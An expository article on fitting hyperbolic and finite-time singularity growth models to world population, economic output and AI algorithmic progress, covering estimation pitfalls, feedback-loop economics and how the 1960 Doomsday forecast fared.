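# Fitting Hyperbolic Growth and Finite-Time Singularity Models to Accelerating Data

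## Hyperbolic growth and how it is fitted

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the level, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is called the critical time, written t_c, and the blow-up is called a finite-time singularity. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, to gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), to share prices and, since 2025, to measures of what AI systems can do. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to two thousand years of world population in *Doomsday* (1960) and obtained a critical time of late 2026. Since no population can be infinite, researchers have disagreed ever since about what a good fit is evidence for. Much of that disagreement comes from the mathematics of the curve and how people estimate it.

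### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If y is the level of some quantity and t is time, then

dy/dt = s·y

where s is the growth rate. A population growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, however large it already is. One consequence, which Von Foerster and colleagues pointed to, is that exponential growth needs no interaction between the members of a population. If two isolated islands each grow at 2%, their combined population also grows at 2%, and it makes no difference whether the islanders ever meet. Real people do meet. They compete for land, which should slow growth as numbers rise, and they copy each other's inventions, which might speed it up.

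To allow for this, let the growth rate depend on the level. In the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the equation becomes

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives a percentage growth rate of s·y^B. The scale exponent, B, is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the level. Doubling the level doubles the growth rate if B = 1 and raises it by about 41% if B = 0.5. Growth is exponential if B = 0, and if B is negative, the growth rate falls as the level rises.

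The solution takes two steps. Divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from a starting level y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sB·t

When B is positive, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero at t_c = y₀^(−B)/(sB). At that moment y^(−B) is zero, which means that y is infinite. Rewriting the solution in terms of the time remaining gives the form that most of the literature uses:

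y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

Putting this back into s·y^B, the constant s cancels, and the percentage growth rate is

1/[B(t_c − t)]

On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate depends only on B and the time left before the singularity, and it doubles when that time halves.

A population of one million that doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, and so on, would double infinitely many times within 2,000 years, because the intervals 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … add up to 2,000. This is the case B = 1 with t_c at year 2,000.

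| Year | Years left | Population | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 million | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 4 million | 0.2% |
| 1,750 | 250 | 8 million | 0.4% |
| 1,990 | 10 | 200 million | 10% |
| 1,999 | 1 | 2 billion | 100% |

If the population had kept its first doubling time of 1,000 years, it would have reached only four million by year 2,000. Nearly all of the difference between the two histories comes at the end of the period.

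B need not be 1. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the singularity comes about 3,400 years from the start when B = 0.5 and about 15,000 years from the start when B = 0.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001) stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive exponent, however small, is enough to produce a finite-time singularity.

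### Other curves that accelerate

A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, which includes hyperbolic growth, output becomes infinite in finite time. The standard Type I case is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the level grows exponentially. Roodman finds it in a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee.

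Hyperbolic and double-exponential growth differ in how strongly the growth rate responds to size. In the hyperbolic example in the table above, each doubling of the population doubles the growth rate, so the doubling times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. These add up to 2, so the population becomes infinite in a finite time. Under double-exponential growth, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. In the long run the doubling times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series whose sum has no limit, so the population stays finite at all times. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings when the data are noisy.

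The other rival is the S-curve, which rises and then levels off. In its textbook form, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls linearly as the level rises, and growth stops at a ceiling. Von Foerster and colleagues mention that it has worked well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Well below the ceiling, the growth rate has hardly begun to fall, so the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. An S-curve can also imitate a hyperbola if the logarithm of the level follows the S. The growth rate then rises before it falls, and an observer who has seen only the rise cannot easily tell that a fall is coming. The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate from early data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* (2019), on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, reports that projections of the epidemic's final size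 stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

The hyperbolic equation can be derived from the logistic equation. Johansen and Sornette start from the logistic equation and let the population ceiling rise with population, because larger populations invent better farming and medicine. If the ceiling rises faster than in proportion to population, the term that slows growth soon becomes negligible, leaving the hyperbolic equation. Which curve a population follows therefore depends on whether its ceiling keeps rising fast enough, and past data can show only that it has done so until now.

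Two studies that both report a hyperbola may also be describing different curves if one of them transforms the data before fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to the hyperbola a + b/(t₀ − t), on four measures of AI capability. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI fits the curves to the logarithm of this horizon. On that scale, a straight line means exponential growth of the horizon itself, an exponential curve means double-exponential growth, and a hyperbola means growth steeper than the hyperbolic growth defined above. Johansen and Sornette similarly fit their power law to the logarithm of world output.

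### The log-log plot

Taking logarithms of the solution gives

ln y = −(1/B)·ln(t_c − t) + constant

This is the equation of a straight line, so a plot of the logarithm of the level against the logarithm of the time remaining shows hyperbolic growth as a line whose slope is set by 1/B.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) plots gross world product since 10,000 BCE in three ways. On ordinary axes, the series looks like a hockey stick. On a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth would be a straight line, but the series still bends upward. The third plot also makes the horizontal axis logarithmic, counting the years left until 2047 and giving each tenfold drop in that number the same width. The points now fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to ripples on it. The axis never reaches 2047, because the time left can be divided by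 ten forever without reaching zero, and the line keeps climbing all the while. If extended, it passes $500 trillion in 2037 and about $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

The plot makes the fit look better than it is, because the analyst has to choose t_c before drawing the horizontal axis. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that the points should fall on a line "if (and only if)" the date is right, but in practice this is a weak test of the date. Johansen and Sornette drew the plot for world population with critical times of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the acceleration in the second half of the data. The later dates fitted recent centuries better and early centuries somewhat worse. When they added a constant to the curve and estimated t_c from the data, the fit gave 2078.

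The growth-rate formula shows why the data constrain the singularity date t_c so weakly. If a quantity is now growing at 2% a year, B(t_c − t) must equal 50, which is true of B = 1 with 50 years left, B = 0.5 with 100 years left and B = 0.25 with 200. These curves all have the same level and growth rate today, and differ only in how fast the growth rate has been rising. That is much harder to measure than the growth rate itself, particularly when the early data are rough.

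Johansen and Sornette describe direct fits with t_c left free as "highly degenerate" because many different solutions fit about equally well, with typical errors that differ by a few percent at most. They therefore fix t_c and estimate only the slope, which they say gives reliable and unique results. But the slope is unique only for the t_c they chose, so the ambiguity remains in the choice of t_c.

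### Fitting levels and fitting changes

There are two main ways to estimate the curve from data. The older one fits the level as a function of the date. The analyst takes the solved equation and finds the values of t_c, B and s that bring the curve closest to the data, usually by minimising the sum of the squared gaps (least squares). Von Foerster and colleagues did this and reported a critical time of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Roodman suspects that they first chose t_c somewhat informally, since fixing it leaves an ordinary straight-line regression that one could do by hand in 1960.

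The second approach fits changes. It uses the differential equation itself, in which growth depends on the level, to model each observation from the one before. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer calculated the annual growth rate of population between each pair of neighbouring dates and regressed it on the population at the earlier date. The regression includes neither the calendar date nor t_c. Instead, t_c is calculated afterwards from the estimates of s and B and the latest level.

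Fitting population levels to dates and fitting changes in population would give the same result if the population followed the curve exactly, but the two methods treat departures from it very differently. A plague that killed a quarter of the population in 1350 would also leave the population lower in 1400 and 1500, because fewer people would have fewer descendants and, if the hyperbolic equation is right, because a smaller population also grows more slowly. A fit of levels counts this shortfall again at every later observation, as though each were an independent error, while a fit of changes counts the plague only in the interval when it happened and measures later growth from the population that was left.

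Least squares assumes that the gaps between curve and data are independent. When one shock shifts a whole run of observations, thirty data points may hold only as much information as a handful of independent ones, and the usual formulas give margins of error that are far too narrow. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed a random walk on the date. A random walk moves up or down by chance at each step and has no trend, yet the fitted trend line typically accounted for about 44% of the variation, and longer series did not lower that share. Standard statistical tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

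Fitting a model to running totals can make its error bars much too narrow. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise, using a model that included chance. They then fitted a smooth model without chance to each outbreak, once to the weekly new cases and once to the running total. Estimates of how fast the disease spread were about right on average either way, but the 99% intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The fit to a running total looks excellent mostly because adding up the weekly counts smooths them.

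Published work shows the same pattern. According to *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (2015), a review, the median confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts than in models fitted to separate weekly counts or similar data. That comparison covers only 16 estimates from different models, so the simulation is the better evidence. The parallel with population is also inexact. A running total of cases carries every past reporting error forward, whereas an estimate of population in 1700 need not repeat the mistakes in the estimate for 1600. But population does carry forward the effects of past plagues, wars and good harvests, which is enough to break the assumption of independence. The ±5.5 years on the 1960 date may therefore be too narrow.

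Fitting changes rather than levels also has weaknesses. If a historian's figure for 1500 is too high, growth before 1500 looks too fast and growth after it too slow, so measurement errors distort the fit more than they would a fit of levels. Roodman also objects that Kremer's regression adds a random error of the same form to every interval, whatever its length. A shock in one five-year period changes the level at which the next period starts, and therefore the next period's growth rate, so two five-year steps of the model do not add up to one ten-year step. Roodman instead lets random shocks act continuously, which makes the model consistent for intervals of any length.

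### Testing a fit on data it has not used

A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a hyperbola over an exponential. The exponential is the hyperbola with B = 0, so the hyperbola, being more general, can never do worse on the data used to fit it. A harder test is an out-of-sample test, which fits the curve to part of the record and checks how well it predicts the rest.

Epoch AI's version starts by fitting each candidate curve to the earliest four or five data points and measuring its errors on all later data. It then adds one observation at a time, refitting and measuring again, until the end of the series. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after the last fitted observation. Roodman's version suits a model with random shocks, which predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single number. He fitted his model to output up to 1700,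 simulated many possible paths from there to 1820, and checked where actual output in 1820 fell among them. He repeated this for the other dates that had enough earlier data.

Such tests can check a model only over the period the data cover. A hyperbola and an exponential diverge mainly in the last stretch before t_c, and how early we can tell them apart depends on the noise. If a hyperbola gives the best predictions six months ahead, that is decent evidence that growth has been speeding up. It is much weaker evidence for a singularity date decades away, because a double exponential might have predicted those six months nearly as well.

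### What a singularity in a fitted model can mean

The economist Robert Solow remarked that saying a quantity will eventually pass any limit is very different from saying it will do so "before Christmas". Some economists would reject hyperbolic models solely because they predict infinity in finite time. Roodman thinks this is too hasty. In his view, an infinity shows that a model is being used outside the range in which it is accurate, because something that was safe to ignore at lower levels no longer is.

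Roodman suggests that the simple equation leaves several things out. It treats growth as continuous, with every gain reinvested at once, but inventions take time to spread. With any delay, the curve no longer reaches infinity, though it can still become enormous. In Roodman's toy economy, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. Energy and natural resources are also limited. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. People would also change their behaviour long before output was doubling every week. Since delays still allow a very large boom but resource limits can turn it into a crash, the singularity can't be used to predict even whether output will rise or fall.

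Johansen and Sornette write that singularities are "mathematical idealisations" that in reality foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. A quantity that cannot be infinite must leave the hyperbolic path at some point before t_c, but the equation gives no support for the further claim that the departure will be abrupt or come near t_c. They put the critical time for world population at about 2052, although by their account population growth had peaked in 1970, some eighty years earlier. If the curve and its estimated parameters are right, t_c is the latest date by which the quantity must have left the hyperbolic path. It may already have done so by the time anyone fits the curve.

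## How feedback produces accelerating growth

A fitted hyperbola is more believable if there is a reason for the growth rate to rise with size. Economists have a fairly simple explanation, in which more people come up with more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and those people come up with still more ideas. This loop can produce hyperbolic growth, steady growth or growth that tapers off, depending on how strong each link is. Researchers now use the same algebra to study AI systems that do AI research.

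### The loop between population and ideas

Ronald Lee modelled this loop in 1988, and Kremer adapted the model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer's version relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A field can feed only a limited number of people, but a better way of ploughing can be used on every field at once, and inventing it takes the same effort however many farmers use it. Ideas also cross borders, so the relevant population is all the people in contact with each other. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which did not become rich by inventing most of what it uses.

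Kremer starts with production. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population P and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. If α is 2/3, doubling the population raises output by about 59%, so output per person falls by about 21%.

In Malthus's account, population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Kremer's simple version makes this adjustment instant, so income per person stays constant. Holding Y/P constant in the production equation makes P proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), which is A³ when α is 2/3. Doubling the technology level A then supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

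Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that inventions improve technology by a given percentage. If g is research productivity per person, then

growth rate of A = g·P

Population moves with the cube of technology, so it grows three times as fast:

growth rate of P = g·P/(1−α) = 3g·P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Because the derivation holds income per person fixed, every gain in technology leads to more people, and population is tied to technology so closely that a single equation describes both.

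Lee's model has much the same feedback loop but produces double-exponential growth, which has no singularity. Roodman points out that Kremer brought the singularity back by changing the form of the equations. Since such similar loops can produce either result, the loop is a good reason to expect acceleration but a weaker reason to expect a critical time.

Kremer and Lee also differ on why a larger population speeds up technological progress. By Kremer's account, Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have relieved the pressure and slowed invention, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

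Population cannot keep adjusting instantly to technology, as it does in Kremer's simple model, because technology improves faster and faster while biology limits population growth. Once technology gets ahead, income per person starts to rise. In Kremer's fuller model, people also have fewer children once income passes some level, so population growth eventually falls even without famine or exhausted resources. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880, after which more output no longer led to more people. The theory's ability to explain both the acceleration and its end counts in its favour, although Kremer built in the fall in fertility after it had happened.

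### Why steady growth needs a special assumption

Since about 1900, income per person in the richest countries has grown at roughly 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up. Roodman argues that acceleration is the normal case and that this steady growth needs explaining.

His model economy has four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital (skills and education). People reinvest part of output in each input, and each wears out at a constant rate. Every input is endogenous, meaning that its changes are determined within the model. Leaving wear aside, the growth rate of each input is a product of powers of all the input levels. For growth rates to stay constant while the inputs grow, those powers must cancel exactly. Steady growth therefore corresponds to B = 0 in the one-variable equation, and almost any other choice of parameters rules it out. Typically, growth rates either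 rise without limit or fall until the inputs are shrinking through wear.

Roodman uses two simulations to show how sensitive such a system is to its starting values. Population starts at 1 in both, and the other three inputs start at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the slightly higher start grows slowly for millennia and then explodes around 1800, while the other never gets out of poverty. Roodman chose the higher starting value to produce the 1800 date.

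Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by leaving some inputs outside the feedback loop. In the model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain. Capital responds to output, but each extra machine adds less than the last, so the economy's growth settles to a rate set by technology and labour. Davidson reviewed papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assume technology improves at a constant exponential rate. Those projections are poor evidence against acceleration because their steady growth comes from that assumption.

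Roodman's result holds only if output feeds back into every input. In the late nineteenth century, population stopped responding to output as it had before, so the result does not imply that a modern economy must grow explosively, but it does mean that steady growth needs an explanation.

In *Population and Ideas* (1998), Charles Jones accepts that every growth model needs a linear equation somewhere, meaning that some quantity must grow in proportion to its own size. He proposes population as the natural choice, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. If population grows at a constant rate, so can the number of researchers, and technology can then improve at a constant rate even as each new idea takes more work than the last.

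Roodman calls this sensible but doubts that it fits the United States. Population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person averaged 1.7% a year and showed no matching decline. Jones's explanation, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, is that rising education, better allocation of resources and a growing share of effort going to research kept US growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. None of these can continue for ever, so growth should eventually slow. The account still holds, but the steady growth it was meant to explain becomes something of a coincidence, because temporary boosts happened to offset slowing population growth.

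### When ideas get harder to find

Both sides of this argument can use the same equation, which economists call the idea production function:

growth rate of A = A^(−β)·R^λ

Here R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

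With a fixed amount of research and a positive β, growth slows indefinitely. If research effort instead grows at a constant rate n, technology settles into Jones's steady growth at rate λn/β, where the extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty.

Feedback occurs when research effort depends on technology. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the scale exponent is λ − β and growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β.

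Suppose λ is 0.8 and technology starts growing at 10% a year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 23%, and the curve reaches infinity after 33 years. If β is 1.1, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 19%. Technology still improves without limit, but by year 33 it has risen only tenfold and its growth rate has halved.

| Years from start | β = 0.5 (accelerating) | β = 0.8 (exponential) | β = 1.1 (slowing) |
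|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 21 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 2,150 | 20 | 8.5 |

Evidence from many industries suggests that β is large. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose steeply while its productivity fell. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's estimate of β is 3.1, with effort measured so that λ is 1. With that value, if research effort rose only in proportion to technology, each doubling of technology would cut its growth rate to less than a quarter. Growth has stayed roughly exponential because research effort has risen much faster than technology.

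Research effort does not have to be proportional to technology. If it rises as A^k, growth accelerates when kλ exceeds β. In Kremer's farming economy, a one-third share for land makes population rise with the cube of technology, so k is 3 and a β of 3.1 would be just high enough to prevent acceleration. But Kremer considers that share generous. If land's share is a tenth and the stock of capital adjusts as well, k is 10, far more than acceleration requires. An estimate of β for the United States since 1930 may tell us little about ancient farmers, but the example shows that hyperbolic growth is possible even when ideas get much harder to find. Roodman calculates that β would have to exceed 10 to remove his four-input economy's tendency to explode, and he gets 4 when he reworks the US data to suit his model.

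Technology might also accelerate without population growth if each idea made the next one easier, which would make β negative. Kremer rejects this possibility for modern times. To reproduce the long-run population record without any effect of population on ideas, β would have to be about −3, so a doubling of technology would make it improve eight times as fast. Kremer estimates that technology did double in the decades after the Second World War, but there was no such acceleration.

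### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, research effort could again rise with technology, this time without more people. Davidson describes a new loop in which more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea production function to this case. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls. One simple measure of efficiency is the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort and so lead to further improvements in algorithms.

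They ask when this loop would produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of efficiency rises with its level while outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stay fixed. This is a demanding standard. AI could make research much faster and still fall short of it, because each advance might raise the difficulty of the next by more than it raised research effort. In the notation used above, the condition is

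(λ/β) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The product of the two elasticities is k, so the condition is again that kλ exceed β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, and stresses that crossing it does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A very capable system could remain below the threshold if further progress were hard enough.

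Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate each term. On a steady path, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume both have been tripling each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. With these values, growth accelerates by itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

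To see how close the loop is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

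Whether 9% falls short of the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The tripling is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development together. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI's contribution was growing, so the most recent points may have been worth more. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The formula for λ/β also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable when growth begins to accelerate. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it is too rough to settle which side of the threshold AI research is on.

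The elasticities can also change, and limited computing power is the most likely reason for them to fall. AI companies use a lot of computing power to test ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every idea needs a test and the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

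Training compute could also be a limit. Some algorithms help only in very large models, and there is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. In the extreme case, algorithmic improvements beyond a certain point would have no effect until companies bought more chips.

AI might also help with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI research reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute then falls by about half and stops falling, however much better AI gets at improving that process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A hyperbola might fit the data well during the spurt, but its critical time would not be a meaningful forecast.

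Writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Acceleration without a loop

Technology can also speed up simply because people put more into research. It follows from the idea production function that the growth rate of A itself changes at a percentage rate of

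λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

Growth accelerates whenever this is positive, whatever the reason for the increase in research effort.

Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that technology and research effort are each growing at a steady 10% a year. Investors then start expanding research by 20% a year, for reasons unrelated to technology. The growth rate of technology climbs from 10% towards 20% and levels off there. There is no feedback from technology to research, and no singularity follows. Yet at the moment of the change, the growth rate is rising exactly as fast as on a hyperbola with B = 1 that reaches infinity in ten years.

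| Years after the change | Technology, with research growing at 20% | Hyperbola (B = 1, t_c at year 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4.2 | infinite |

The two paths differ by about 0.3% after two years and just over 1% after three. An analyst with real measurements of technology alone could not tell them apart until much later.

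Inputs to AI have grown very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Inputs that grow at a constant rate, however fast, eventually produce steady progress rather than lasting acceleration. Progress speeds up if the inputs start to grow faster, and it can keep speeding up for some time afterwards while it catches up with them.

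It is also unclear which inputs count as coming from outside. When a company spends its AI revenue on chips, better AI has funded more compute, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate economic feedback loop. They also note that most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. Investors may be responding to past progress in AI, or to hopes that have little to do with it. To attribute an acceleration to AI doing research, an analyst would need to know how fast the number of researchers and the amount of compute were growing, what funded them, and whether progress sped up by more than their growth can explain.

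## Curves fitted to world population

The oldest forecast of this kind, published by Von Foerster and colleagues in *Science* in 1960, used a formula that predicted the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion. Few fitted curves have been tested for so long, and since 1950 population has been one of the better-measured quantities to which anyone has fitted a hyperbola.

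### The 1960 fit

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and become easier prey. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for most species but thought people were different because they can communicate. In their game theory terms, animals that can't coordinate play against each other, and what one gains another mostly loses. People can form coalitions, and if everyone joined the same one, humanity would be a single player with nature as its opponent. A bigger coalition should play better, so they supposed that the growth rate rises as a power of the population.

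This argument says which way the effect should go but not how strong it is, so they estimated the strength from data. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another source, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is 1/B, so the scale exponent B is about 1.01. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, likewise treats the yearly increase as depending on the square of the population, which is the case B = 1. The 1960 formula missed the data by about 7% on average. By its own logic, population needs about half of the time remaining to double, which means 34 years from 1960 but only five or so from 2016.

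The .87 in the formula corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke and points to the margin of error of five and a half years. But the birthday appears in the fitted estimate as well as in the original paper's title. Two decimal places of a year specify a date to within less than four days, so a genuine least-squares estimate had roughly a 1 in 100 chance of matching the birthday. This gives some support to Roodman's suspicion that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the critical time before they fitted the rest of the curve.

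They were confident about the rough date, whether or not the exact date was a joke. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% figure is misleading because it compares 68 years with nearly two thousand. Under the formula, population would grow more than ninefold between 1960 and 2020, as much as in the previous six centuries.

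### How the forecast did

The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with the UN's mid-year figures, the last of which is a projection. As a simpler alternative to the formula, the final column extends the actual 1960 population forward at a constant growth rate of about 1.9% a year, the average for the 1950s.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Constant growth at the 1950s rate (billions) |
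|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 4.01 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 6.45 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 7.80 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 9.43 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.30 | 10.6 |

*Science* printed the first responses to the paper, along with replies, in 1961, well before later data could test it. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) uses von Foerster's archive to tell some of the story behind them. The journal sent von Foerster a letter it planned to publish, and he took it for criticism and wrote a withering answer. He had to revise his answer in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. In April 1962, von Foerster and his two co-authors published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers call a calculation a projection if it works out what follows from stated assumptions, and a forecast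 if it says what will happen. The main disagreement about the 1960 paper is still whether it contains a projection or a forecast.

*Science* published two later checks of the formula, both listed in Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population*. They are "Is Doomsday on Target?" by the mathematician James Serrin (July 1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). On the UN's current figures, population was about 13% above the formula's value in 1975 and still several percent above it in 1987.

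By then population was no longer following the curve, although being ahead of schedule sounded like alarming confirmation. The formula gives increases of 29% from 1960 to 1975 and 40% from 1975 to 1990, but the actual increases were 35% and 31%. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Population stayed above the curve for decades afterwards only because of the lead it had built up. Checking growth rates would have exposed the failure about twenty years before checking levels did.

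The formula's prediction overtook the actual population in about 1994. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that the population was still slightly ahead of the prediction at that point, halfway to doomsday, but that the data no longer supported the model once he included figures up to 2010. He proposed curves that level off instead. MacEachern dates the formula's problems to around 1993 and told Gibbs that it had been relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s.

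However, the constant-growth column was more accurate than the hyperbola at every later date in the table. Constant growth has the advantage of starting from the true 1960 level. If the hyperbola is scaled up by 8% to give it the same start, it reaches 3.9 billion in 1975 and 7.4 billion in 2000, but constant growth is still closer to the actual population in both years. The formula's record, even in its good decades, is therefore no evidence that growth was still accelerating hyperbolically.

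### Why growth stopped accelerating

Leaving migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. In the farming economies of Kremer's theory, more output meant more people, but by the late nineteenth century families in the industrial countries were having fewer children as they got richer. World population growth still kept speeding up until the 1960s, mainly because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in countries where birth rates remained high.

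Acceleration from falling death rates can't last, because death rates can't fall below zero. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every thousand people. If birth rates had stayed there and nobody had died again, population would have grown at 3.5% a year. Under the 1960 formula, growth reaches that rate by 1998 and 10% by 2017. For population to stay on the hyperbola, birth rates would have had to rise enormously, whatever happened to food or medicine.

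Instead they fell, and the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to replace the parents' generation. The usual explanations reinforce one another. When nearly all children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and as women's earnings rise, so does the income they give up by staying at home. Contraception lets couples limit births accordingly. Some governments, most of all China's, also pushed birth rates down faster. In the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate depends only on the size of the population, not on how many children people want.

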